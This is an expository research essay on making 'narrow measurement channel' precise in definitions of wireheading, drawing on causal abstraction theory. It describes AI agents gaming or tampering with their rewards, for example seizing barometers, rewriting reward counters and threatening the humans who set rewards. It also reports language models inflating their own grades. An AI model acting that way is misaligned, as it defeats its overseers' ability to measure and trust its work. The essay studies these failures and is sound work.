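# Can "the agent controls a narrow measurement channel" be made precise? Causal abstraction and the definition of reward tampering

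## Wireheading, measurement channels and the question of narrowness

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) takes actions, receives a number (the reward), and learns to act in ways that make the reward high. The designers want something to happen in the world, but the agent receives only the number, which some instrument or person must produce by measuring the world. Wireheading is the failure in which the agent takes over the measurement and neglects the thing being measured. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, trace the word to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put an electrode into a rodent's brain to stimulate "reward" directly. The rats could trigger the stimulation by pressing a button, and they soon became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019)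 recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

Wireheading is harder to define in an AI system. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) proposed that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the goal the channel is meant to measure. He described wireheading as a failure of abstraction and left the meaning of "narrow" to judgement. Research on causal abstraction studies when a coarse causal description of a system agrees with a detailed one, so it is a natural place to look for an exact definition of "narrow". No published work seems to develop such a definition in full.

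### The weather-controlling AI

Armstrong's definition grew out of a set of cases. An AI controls the weather, its task is to increase air pressure, and it gets reward for doing so. It could go about this in several ways:

- It rewrites its own reward counter.
- It alters the wire that feeds the counter.
- It threatens the humans who decide what goes onto the wire.
- It seizes the world's barometers and makes them show high pressure.
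- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
- It builds one dome around the whole planet and pumps in extra air.
- It fills the atmosphere with CO₂, which also raises the pressure.

Armstrong regards every case from the counter to the small domes as clear wireheading, and the planetary dome as clearly not wireheading. He found the CO₂ case harder to classify. Someone who asks for higher pressure so that people can enjoy better weather does not want an atmosphere full of CO₂, so this is certainly a failure of alignment (the AI does something its designers did not want). But the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, on the same scale as the goal, and Armstrong concludes that it has done more than manipulate a measurement.

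Under the small domes, every barometer still works and correctly reports the pressure of the air that touches it. A definition in terms of broken or falsified instruments would therefore miss this case. Everitt and colleagues make the same observation about cameras. A camera still shows whatever is in front of it when an agent puts a picture in front of the lens, but the picture changes the relation between the image and the features of the world that matter for the task. Likewise, the domes disrupt the relation between the barometers' readings and the atmosphere.

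Armstrong also imagines the small domes growing until they merge into one. At some point, wireheading becomes an odd but legitimate way of raising air pressure, and because the transition is smooth, he infers that ambiguous cases must exist. A commenter on the post objected that no reasonably simple utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) would lead an optimal agent to build medium-sized domes, so the series has a gap in the middle. That may well be true of optimal agents, but a real agent could run out of building material halfway, and someone would then have to classify the half-finished domes.

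### A definition between two others

Armstrong's definition starts from a goal, G, which the designers may have left unstated. An agent is wireheading when it tampers with "some narrow measurement channel" and does so "instead of moving towards G". The designers relied on the channel to measure G, and the tampering stops it from doing that. He arrived at this wording after rejecting one kind of definition as too specific for his cases and another as too general.

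Armstrong calls the specific kind of writing on wireheading "prescriptivist", and admits to having written some of it himself. The author sets up a particular situation, often with a causal diagram (a drawing with arrows from causes to effects), and defines wireheading as the violation of some causal assumption in it. For example, the agent wireheads if it changes the measured value without changing the thing being measured. Armstrong considers this approach correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't cover every case.

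Majha and colleagues, for example, draw diagrams with separate nodes for the state of the world, the agent's observation, the reward function and the reward signal. An arrow from the agent's action to the state is the intended route, and arrows from the action to the other nodes are opportunities to wirehead. They tested several of these opportunities in a simulated grid of tiles. In one version, stepping on a blue tile lets the agent replace its reward signal with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶, and agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently did so. The measurement channel is clear in such a simulation because Majha and colleagues drew it themselves. In the weather example, somebody would have to decide whether the air beside a barometer belongs to the "state" or to the "observation", and the verdict on the small domes would depend on that decision. Majha and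 colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is a difficult modelling choice.

A more recent formal version runs into the same difficulty in a more instructive way. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call an action "task-focused" if it influences the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world. In symbols, the probability of observing o after action a, given the resulting state s′, doesn't depend on a:

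O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Wireheading means choosing an action for which this equation fails. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wireheading action that always yields a reward of 1 is available everywhere, and no task-focused action yields more than some r < 1 on average. Then wireheading provably beats any task-focused action by at least 1 − r in expected discounted reward, whatever the agent's discount rate. In the paper's experiments, language models graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarization task climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20.

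Under this formal definition, whether the small domes count as wireheading depends on how coarsely s′ describes the world. If s′ records the pressure of every pocket of air on the planet, building the domes changes s′ and the barometers respond to it as they always did, so the equation holds and the domes count as task-focused. If s′ records only the mean pressure of the atmosphere, the barometers can read high or low at the same s′ depending on whether the agent has built domes, so the equation fails and the domes count as wireheading. Neither Armstrong nor Africa and Ting draw this comparison, but it bears directly on Armstrong's remark about abstraction.

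The definition that Armstrong found too general, from an earlier forum post, equates wireheading with a divergence between a true utility and a substitute utility that the agent computes from its model of reality. That covers nearly every instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people or machines optimize it. It even covers the CO₂ case, because an agent whose model leaves out the composition of the air won't count a CO₂-rich atmosphere as bad and will exploit the divergence between its model and what the designers value.

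Armstrong accepts that all wireheading is an instance of Goodhart's law but denies that every instance of Goodhart's law is wireheading. His counterexample is teaching to the test. A school that drills its pupils for an exam is optimizing a proxy, but teachers would drill skills and have pupils memorize facts anyway, and except in extreme cases the school has not gained control of a narrow channel. His verdicts on the video games CoastRunners and SimCity also depend on how rich each game is.

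### In the eye of the beholder

Earlier the same year, Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, had argued that wireheading exists only relative to some goal and is not a natural category. Suppose a human tester presses a button whenever an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the "tester" is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, then the AI has done exactly what they wanted. The software and the behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the designers' goal differs.

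Even a complete causal description of the agent and its surroundings will not contain the verdict, so whoever applies a formal definition has to supply G. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a small example. An agent moves around a grid and gets reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two of the floor tiles represent settings of the reward function, and the agent can flip a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes will set both to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. This is tampering only because the designers interpret those two tiles as their reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that the standard mathematical description of such a task (a Markov decision process, which lists states, actions and rewards) does not determine whether tampering has occurred.

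The definition can be relative to a goal G without being vague, just as speed is relative to a frame of reference and physicists can still measure it. Once someone has fixed G, the rest of the definition could in principle be exact.

### The parts that need analysis

Armstrong's sentence combines three conditions that a precise version has to spell out: the channel stops measuring G, the channel is narrow, and the agent controls it.

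"Stops measuring" presupposes that the channel measured G before, and it can only have done so under certain conditions. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an online explainer, illustrates this with an example in which the designers want one apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button when they see it there. The article models this as a toy problem with variables E₁ to Eₙ, where E₁ records whether the apricot is on the plate. Early in training, the agent has a restricted range of actions, only the first few variables change, and the reward always equals E₁. Later, the agent has a wider range of actions and can change the remaining variables, some of which produce reward with no apricot on the plate. For instance, the agent could use a fake apricot or get hold of the button. The channel itself need not have changed between the two phases. It was always accurate under one set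 of conditions and inaccurate under another, so a precise definition has to specify which conditions it refers to.

Armstrong explains "narrow" in two ways. The measuring system is, "in some sense", "much smaller" than the property it measures, and the abstract goal has collapsed into the output of the channel. He gives a formula for neither. Size is easy to compare for barometers, which take up a tiny part of the atmosphere, but it is less clear what to compare when the AI threatens the humans who set the reward. They could count as small because there are few of them or because only a few of their statements matter. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, also traced the fuzziness to the word "narrow", and doubted that the category is much use. Armstrong did not expect a perfectly sharp definition. He wanted clear examples on both sides and some ambiguous ones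 between them, which suggests that a good formal version would assign degrees of narrowness instead of classifying every case as narrow or not.

Wireheading differs from a faulty instrument in that an agent controls the measurement channel. If a storm damages the barometers and they all read high, the channel has stopped measuring G, but no agent has wireheaded. The case of the threatened humans shows that an agent can also control the channel through other people's decisions.

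Read strictly, the words "instead of moving towards G" exclude an agent that tampers but also does some honest work. Africa and Ting found this mixture in another model, Mistral-7B, which kept a moderate accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its own grades. It seems more sensible to ask whether the manipulation itself moves the world towards G than whether the agent also does something useful.

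### Hacking, gaming, tampering

Researchers use several overlapping terms for these failures, and "reward hacking" is usually the broadest. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy for the reward and thereby performing poorly by the true reward. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They also use the word "narrower", but to describe a reward function that leaves out some terms of the true one, not the size of a measuring device.

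A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested a tidy division of reward hacking, which covers every case in which the observed reward differs from true performance. It is reward gaming if the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering if the agent modifies that process. In these terms, the commenter wrote, Armstrong's wireheading is "tampering with goal measurement".

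Everitt and colleagues further divide tampering into reward function tampering and input tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the program that computes the reward, with that program's output, or with the human feedback that trains it. The rewritten counter and the altered wire fit this category, and the threatened humans fit it more loosely. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone and feeds it misleading information about the world. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The seized barometers and the small domes are also input tampering in this sense. Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relation between the task-relevant features and the input "beyond its intended range of variation", so this definition also depends on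 the designers' intentions.

The division between tampering and gaming is not strict. Everitt and colleagues separate the two, yet describe input tampering as a kind of gaming because the agent fools a reward function that remains intact. More recent usage also varies. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reserves "wireheading" and "tampering" for direct manipulation of reward channels, and uses "hacking" and "gaming" for the exploitation of misspecified objectives. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms. Its main distinction is between flawed reward signals and environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates specification gaming from tampering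 with the reward function's inputs, because people apply the word "wireheading" to both.

Another reader asked Armstrong why wireheading should be distinguished from other reward hacking, given that a reward function matching the real goals would cure both. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. For example, Africa and Ting say that designers should respond to a badly specified reward by specifying it better, whereas wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. The small domes make this distinction less clear. Designers could respond to them by guarding the air around the barometers, or by rewriting the reward to use more and better-placed instruments, and it isn't obvious that one of these is the proper remedy and the other a workaround.

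### Causal models, interventions and contexts

Structural causal models provide a language for defining "measures" and "manipulates" precisely, which is needed to make Armstrong's three conditions exact. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. A context is a full specification of the outside conditions, which no equation in the model explains.

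Take three variables: the mean air pressure P, the barometer reading B and the reward R. The outside conditions are the weather, U₁, and the instrument's error, U₂. With pressure in hectopascals, and a reward that simply copies the reading, the equations are:

P = U₁

B = P + U₂

R = B

In the context with U₁ = 1,013 and U₂ = 0, all three variables equal 1,013. An intervention replaces a variable's own equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the reading to 1,040 is usually written do(B = 1,040). Changes pass only from causes to their effects, so raising the reading this way raises the reward but does not change the air pressure.

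| Situation | P | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,013 | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| do(P = 1,040): the AI really raises the pressure | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| do(B = 1,040): the AI seizes the barometer | 1,013 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| do(R = 1,040): the AI rewrites the counter | 1,013 | 1,013 | 1,040 |
| Different context, U₂ = 27: the barometer is faulty | 1,013 | 1,040 | 1,040 |

An observer who sees only the reward cannot tell honest success from any of the failures. An observer who also sees the pressure can tell that something has gone wrong, but not whether the agent has seized the barometer or the barometer is faulty, because P, B and R take the same values in both cases. The agent replaced an equation in the first case, whereas in the second the equations stood and the context was unusual. A formal account of control therefore needs more than a list of values. Everitt and colleagues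 address this with causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and its objective to a causal graph.

The small domes need one more variable, A, for the pressure of the air right next to the barometer. In ordinary conditions A = P, and the barometer reads B = A + U₂. Pumping air into a small dome is do(A = 1,040), which raises the reading and the reward but leaves P at 1,013. The barometer's equation doesn't change, as it shouldn't. The planetary dome and the CO₂ are both do(P = 1,040), which agrees with Armstrong's view that neither is wireheading but doesn't show what is wrong with the CO₂.

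However, the model doesn't represent size. It treats the whole atmosphere as one variable and the air beside the barometer as another, so it can't express that one is "much smaller" than the other. It also can't represent a medium-sized dome, which would change only some of the air that makes up P. Representing that dome requires a much more detailed model that divides the air into many separate pieces, with P as their average. The three-variable model is then a coarse summary of the detailed one.

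## When a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one

A coarse model can describe a system accurately and still be wrong about the effects of intervening in it. Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. When they used diets to raise or lower it, some studies found that a higher total made heart disease more likely, and others found that it made heart disease less likely. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute the conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on patients. "Raise total cholesterol" is not an intervention with a definite effect, even though total cholesterol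 can be measured.

The theory of causal abstraction sets out what a coarse model must satisfy to avoid this problem.

### Two routes to one outcome

The theory compares a detailed low-level model L with a high-level model H, which usually has fewer variables. An abstraction map τ turns every complete state of L into a state of H. In the cholesterol case, τ adds LDL to HDL and leaves the heart disease variable unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that τ can also represent a coarse measuring device, such as a thermometer that registers the temperature of a gas but not the motion of its particles. For the same atmosphere, τ could give either the mean air pressure or the average barometer reading.

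Each model also has a set of allowed interventions, whose effects it has to predict correctly. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window without curtains. Somebody can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch, so the allowed interventions are to remove one bulb, the other, both or neither. Doing nothing counts as the "empty" intervention. The modeller chooses the set of allowed interventions, and the choice matters a great deal. In Arbital's apricot example, the reward tracked the apricot under the agent's early actions but not its later ones. A formal model can record that difference as two sets of allowed interventions.

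The last ingredient is an intervention map, ω, which says which high-level intervention each allowed low-level intervention counts as. There are now two ways to get from a low-level intervention i to a high-level outcome. One is to carry out i in the detailed model, let its equations determine the result, and summarize that result with τ. The other is to translate i into ω(i) and carry that out in the coarse model. H is an exact transformation of L if both routes always give the same probabilities:

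τ(Pr_L[i]) = Pr_H[ω(i)] for every allowed low-level intervention i

Here Pr_L[i] is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i. Applying τ to it gives each high-level state the total probability of the low-level states that τ maps to it.

Rubenstein and colleagues place two further conditions on ω. First, every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, which rules out high-level actions with no physical counterpart. Second, ω must preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, as removing both bulbs extends removing one, then its translation must extend the other's translation or equal it.

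Without the order condition, the definition goes wrong. Suppose that X₁ is random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and τ keeps only their sum (along with a third variable that depends on the sum). With no intervention, the sum is always 0. In a high-level model where the sum varies at random, this matches an intervention that fixes the sum at 0. Setting X₂ to 0 in the detailed model makes the sum vary as X₁ does, which matches the high-level model with no intervention. All the probabilities agree, but the coarse model represents an untouched system as manipulated and vice versa. The order condition rules this out because setting X₂ extends doing nothing, but the corresponding high-level interventions don't preserve that order, since doing nothing doesn't extend fixing the sum.

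### When an average can act as a cause

Averages are a case where the definition gives a usable test. Let W₁ to Wₙ be causes and Z₁ to Zₘ effects, with each Z a weighted sum of the W's plus noise. The map τ replaces the W's by their average and the Z's by theirs. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the model with two averages is an exact transformation if every W has the same total weight, a, when its weights in all the Z's are added up. The allowed interventions set all the W's at once, all the Z's at once, both or neither. The average of the Z's then equals an/m times the average of the W's, plus noise. (The original theorem has a/m, which omits a factor of n. Later authors give an/m.)

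A case with two causes and one effect shows why the weights matter. If Z = 2W₁ + 2W₂, with no noise, then setting (W₁, W₂) to (2, 0) or to (0, 2) gives an average of 1 and Z = 4 both times, so "set the average to 1" has one definite effect. If instead Z = 3W₁ + W₂, the same two settings still average 1, but Z is 6 for the first and 2 for the second, so the effect is ambiguous, as in the cholesterol example. An average fails as a cause when some of its parts affect the outcome more than others, as the air touching a barometer affects the reading more than air elsewhere.

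Even with equal weights, the result depends on the allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that none of their example transformations would remain exact under larger sets of interventions. So it makes little sense to ask whether H is an abstraction of L without specifying the interventions.

### How two unrelated models can pass the test

Exactness is easier to achieve when fewer interventions are allowed, but with very few it becomes worthless. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) proves this with an extreme case. It uses any two causal models, say one of an aquarium and one of an election. In each, a single context has probability 1 and only the empty intervention is allowed, so the aquarium always ends up in one particular state, and so does the election. If τ maps every state of the aquarium to the actual result of the election, then running the aquarium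 model and applying τ gives the same result as running the election model. The election model is therefore an exact transformation of the aquarium model, and the reverse holds by the same construction.

This works because the definition checks H only against outcomes that some allowed intervention produces in some context with positive probability. H's equations can be arbitrary for all other outcomes. When few interventions have been made, agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the coarse one has the causes right.

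Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in stages, first removing the freedom to pick convenient probabilities. In a uniform transformation, every probability distribution over the low-level contexts must have a high-level distribution that makes the transformation exact. They show that this is equivalent to having a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that the two routes agree in each context, so the definition no longer needs probabilities. A pair like the aquarium and the election still passes, although Beckers and Halpern write that it fails. Since τ gives the same election result for every state of the aquarium, τ_U can send every aquarium context to the one election context that produces this result, and the two routes agree. Only a later condition on τ excludes the pair.

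The choice of ω leaves another loophole. Suppose that in model A, X₁ causes X₂, which copies it, while in model B the two variables are independent. The only allowed interventions in A set X₁ to 0 or 1, and the only ones in B set both variables to the same value, 0 or 1. Any of these interventions makes both variables equal the chosen value. If τ leaves every state unchanged, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though they disagree about whether X₁ causes X₂. This happens because ω translates "set X₁" as "set X₁ and X₂". When τ leaves every state unchanged, ω should leave every intervention unchanged too.

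Exactness can also hold for a poor choice of τ. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which several counterintuitive choices of τ are exact, because rearranging high-level values that have equal probability doesn't affect the formula. In the experiments of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), sufficiently complex maps aligned networks almost perfectly with an algorithm even when the networks could not do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes that, under minimal conditions and with no limits on the map, every neural network implements every algorithm. Exactness is therefore informative only if we fix τ on other grounds before checking whether the two routes agree. Designers who state that their goal is the mean pressure of the atmosphere have fixed τ in this way for the goal.

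### How τ fixes the intervention map

Beckers and Halpern close the loophole in ω by deriving it from τ. To find out what the low-level intervention do(X = x) counts as, one proceeds as follows:

1. Collect all the low-level states in which X = x, letting every other variable take any value in its range.
2. Apply τ to each of these states.
3. Check whether the resulting high-level states are exactly those in which some high-level variables Y have fixed values y and everything else is free.

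If they are, the intervention counts as do(Y = y). In symbols, with Rst(x) for the set of states that contain the values x:

ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this. If none does, ω_τ is undefined for do(X = x).

Beckers and Halpern's main example is an election with 99 voters, who vote for or against a proposition. The campaign can run either of two advertisements, both or neither. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of a group all have the same probability of voting yes, given which advertisements run. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total number of yes votes. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each group, N₁, N₂ and N₃, and the total with a variable for which side won.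 Applying the three steps to some interventions gives:

| Low-level intervention | High-level states that remain possible | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first advertisement | All those in which it runs | Run the first advertisement |
| Set all 33 votes in group 1, with 20 of them yes | All those with N₁ = 20 | do(N₁ = 20) |
| Set voter 3's vote to yes | All those with N₁ from 1 to 33 | Undefined |
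| Set 32 of the votes in group 1 to yes | All those with N₁ = 32 or 33 | Undefined |
| Do nothing | All | The empty intervention |

Setting one voter's vote rules out N₁ = 0 but doesn't fix N₁ at any value. No high-level intervention does only that, so this one has no high-level counterpart. Setting 32 of the 33 votes has no counterpart either, even though it almost determines the group's total. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) call this kind of action a partial intervention on a high-level variable, and give it as the reason a definition of abstraction needs a set of allowed interventions.

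With ω derived from τ, Beckers and Halpern can define a τ-abstraction. Write L(u, i) for the low-level state that results from intervention i in context u, and similarly for H. Then H is a τ-abstraction of L if

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) for every low-level context u and every allowed low-level intervention i

and if three other conditions hold. Every high-level state must be the image of some low-level state under τ. Every high-level context must be the image of some low-level context under τ_U. And the allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. The condition on states stops H from being more detailed than L. Without it, one could add a switch to H that has no counterpart in L, let τ always report the switch as on, and give H any behaviour at all for when it is off. The same condition excludes the aquarium and the election, because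 τ reached only one of the election's possible states.

The equation for τ-abstraction has the same form as the one for exact transformation, but the modeller has fewer choices. Once they have specified the two models, τ and the allowed low-level interventions, they can't adjust ω or the probabilities to get agreement. Beckers and colleagues then relax the equality into a distance, because they think most high-level models in science are only approximately right.

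### Mass, energy and the empty intervention

A τ-abstraction still lets the modeller leave awkward interventions out of the allowed set. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring the two routes to agree for every low-level intervention that ω_τ can translate, and by requiring every conceivable high-level intervention to be the translation of some low-level one.

Some sensible coarse models fail this stricter test, and one of Beckers and Halpern's examples shows a weakness in ω_τ itself. The low-level model describes an object in the earth's gravity by its velocity v, height h and mass m, none of which affects the others. The high-level model has only the object's kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. If the mass is set to 2 kilograms, velocity and height can still take any values, so every combination of the two energies remains possible. By the three steps above, setting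 the mass therefore counts as the empty intervention.

This answer is wrong. Take an object of 1 kilogram at a height of 1 metre, moving at 1 metre per second. Its kinetic energy is 0.5 joules and its potential energy is 9.81 joules. Setting its mass to 2 kilograms doubles both, but the high-level model, with no intervention applied to it, predicts no change. The three steps depend only on which states remain possible after an intervention, not on which state the equations produce, and an intervention can change the actual state while leaving every state possible.

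Beckers and Halpern fix this by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set velocity, height and mass together. The energies then form a τ-abstraction, though not a strong one.

The other requirement of strong abstraction can also fail. For example, a high-level model of a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels might separately count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting one count restricts the other, so no intervention on the pixels translates to "set the upper count to 5,000". A single count of the black pixels in the two halves taken together avoids this problem and gives a strong abstraction. Similar cases arise in physics. Beckers and colleagues, for example, doubt that it makes sense to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure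 and volume constant.

### Clusters, and setting only part of one

In most applications, each high-level variable summarizes its own cluster of low-level variables, as N₁ summarizes the votes of group 1. Beckers and Halpern call a strong abstraction constructive if these clusters don't overlap and τ computes each high-level variable from its own cluster alone. An additional cluster can hold any low-level variables that the high-level model ignores. The two energies don't fit this pattern, because mass contributes to both.

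Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) offers counterexamples in which the high-level quantities correspond to slanted directions in a space of low-level variables, so each low-level variable contributes to several of them. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves the conjecture for cases where both models and τ are linear and no causal paths cancel each other out. An average is a linear map, so under these conditions it can safely be treated as a summary of a cluster of low-level variables.

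Partial interventions on averages, however, cause a problem when the numbers are unbounded. Votes are bounded, so setting one of them rules out some group totals and leaves ω_τ undefined. But suppose τ takes the average of 100 unbounded real numbers, all currently 0, and somebody sets one of them to 1,000. The other 99 could still bring the average to any value, so every high-level state remains possible. ω_τ therefore translates the change as the empty intervention, as it did with mass, even though the average has risen from 0 to 10.

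Beckers and Halpern overlook this. They write that in Rubenstein and colleagues' model of averages, ω_τ is defined only for interventions that set all the W's, all the Z's, both or neither. By their own definition, it is also defined for interventions that set a single W, and it gives the wrong answer there. Strong abstraction requires agreement for every intervention that ω_τ can translate. So if one takes the definition literally, the model of averages is not a strong abstraction, and hence not a constructive one, although Beckers and Halpern list it as an example of both.

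A more recent definition, from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), avoids the difficulty. It starts with the clusters and a map for each cluster, and builds both τ and the intervention map from these. The intervention map is defined only for interventions that set whole clusters, so setting one of the 100 numbers has no translation, whether or not the numbers are bounded. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under these two maps. The model of averages therefore qualifies, as its inventors intended.

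Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, therefore, partial interventions never have a high-level counterpart. They can still have an effect, as the average that rose to 10 shows. A dome around a single barometer is a partial intervention on mean pressure, because it changes only some of the air that makes up the mean. A coarse model whose only variable for the air is mean pressure can be an exact abstraction of the atmosphere and still make no prediction about the dome, because exactness covers only the interventions that the coarse model can express.

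## Measuring how far a coarse causal model is off

Beckers and colleagues' main example of an inexact abstraction is a 2016 climate model by Chalupka and colleagues. The model replaces the winds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of the equatorial Pacific with one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The model's predictions of how wind affects the ocean are useful but only approximate. Similarly, the average reading of a network of barometers almost never equals the mean pressure of the atmosphere exactly, so every network, with or without domes, would fail a definition that required equality. We need to know how large the difference is and which interventions increase it.

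An abstraction error measures how far off a coarse causal model is. It is the distance between the result of intervening and then abstracting and the result of abstracting and then intervening. Published definitions use different distances and weigh the interventions differently.

### The worst case

Beckers and colleagues start from a metric d_H, which gives the distance between any two high-level states. The error of H as an abstraction of L is then

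d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over i and u of d_H( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

The formula has four parts:

- τ(L(u, i)) is what actually happens, in high-level terms.
- H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) is what the coarse model predicts for the translated context and the translated intervention.
- The maximum runs over all allowed low-level interventions and all low-level contexts, so a single bad combination is enough to make the error large.
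- The minimum picks the translation of contexts that is most favourable to H. Beckers and colleagues do this because they think the translation of contexts plays no major role.

H is a "τ-α approximate abstraction" of L if the error is at most α, and an exact τ-abstraction if the error is 0.

For example, suppose Z = 3W₁ + W₂, as before, where W₁ and W₂ can each be 0, 1 or 2. The only interventions allowed are those that set both variables and give them a whole-number average. The coarse model predicts that Z is 4 times the average.

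| W₁, W₂ | Average | Actual Z | Predicted Z | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The worst-case error is 2. No other coarse model with the same variables has a smaller one, because each model makes a single prediction for an average of 1, and the actual values of Z for that average differ by 4.

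In the probabilistic version, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over contexts with an average weighted by each context's probability. Suppose a barometer reads 27 hectopascals too high in 1% of contexts and is accurate otherwise, and the coarse model treats the reading as equal to the pressure. The worst-case error is 27 hectopascals, but the expected error is 0.27 hectopascals. For users who care only about serious mistakes, they also suggest using the probability that the error reaches some threshold β. If β is 10 hectopascals, that probability is 0.01 for this barometer.

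Both versions keep the maximum over interventions. This suits the study of reward-seeking agents because the weather and instrument faults are random, but the agent chooses its intervention. If we averaged over interventions as well, a coarse model could score well by being right about thousands of actions the agent has no reason to take.

### Ambiguous manipulations

For other purposes, a maximum over all low-level interventions is too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F could in principle superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the mean is 70°F. A model of room temperature would make bad predictions about that room, but nobody heats a room this way. Beckers and colleagues point out that we often know a manipulation only by its high-level description. They cite a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, which showed that such "ambiguous manipulations" cause serious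 problems when we know nothing more about them.

Total cholesterol is the standard example. Suppose a diet that raises the total by 10 points changes the risk of heart disease by +10 units if it works through LDL and by −10 if it works through HDL. A coarse model makes one prediction for "raise the total by 10", so it will be wrong by at least 10 units for one of the two diets. But if doctors prescribe only diets that work through LDL, the prediction "+10" is exactly right. If 5% of the diets work through HDL instead, the same prediction is wrong by 20 units for those diets, so its expected error is 1 unit.

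Beckers and colleagues capture this with a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Write Pr(i | j) for the probability that someone who carries out the high-level intervention j does so by means of the low-level intervention i. This probability has to be positive for every i that translates to j, and zero for every other i. The weighted error is

min over τ_U of max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) d_H( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), j) )

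The formula now takes the maximum only over high-level interventions and, for each one, averages over the ways of carrying it out. The probabilities in that average have to come from knowledge of the mechanism. For example, if a heater has a fan that circulates the air, most ways of reaching 70°F will leave the room at a fairly even temperature.

### Setting a thermometer

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, base their definition on this kind of uncertainty. They ask what it means to intervene on a variable T, the reading of a room thermometer at noon. Setting do(T = t) could mean that someone holds a lighter next to the thermometer shortly before the reading, tapes the needle in place, or swaps the instrument for a digital one that displays only whole degrees. These cases are close to Armstrong's. The lighter affects the thermometer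 as a small dome affects a barometer, and taping the needle corresponds to seizing the instrument.

In their framework, two maps connect each high-level variable to its cluster of low-level variables. A measurement function goes up: it computes the high-level value from the values in the cluster. An intervention kernel goes down: for each high-level intervention, it gives a probability distribution over settings of the low-level variables in the cluster. The error compares two ways of getting from a high-level intervention to a probability distribution over high-level outcomes:

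1. Run the intervention in the high-level model.
2. Draw a low-level intervention from the kernel, run it in the low-level model, and apply the measurement functions to the result.

The distance between the two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution an outcome is drawn from, the divergence is the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if every outcome reveals the toss. The error of the abstraction is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance over all high-level interventions, including the empty one.

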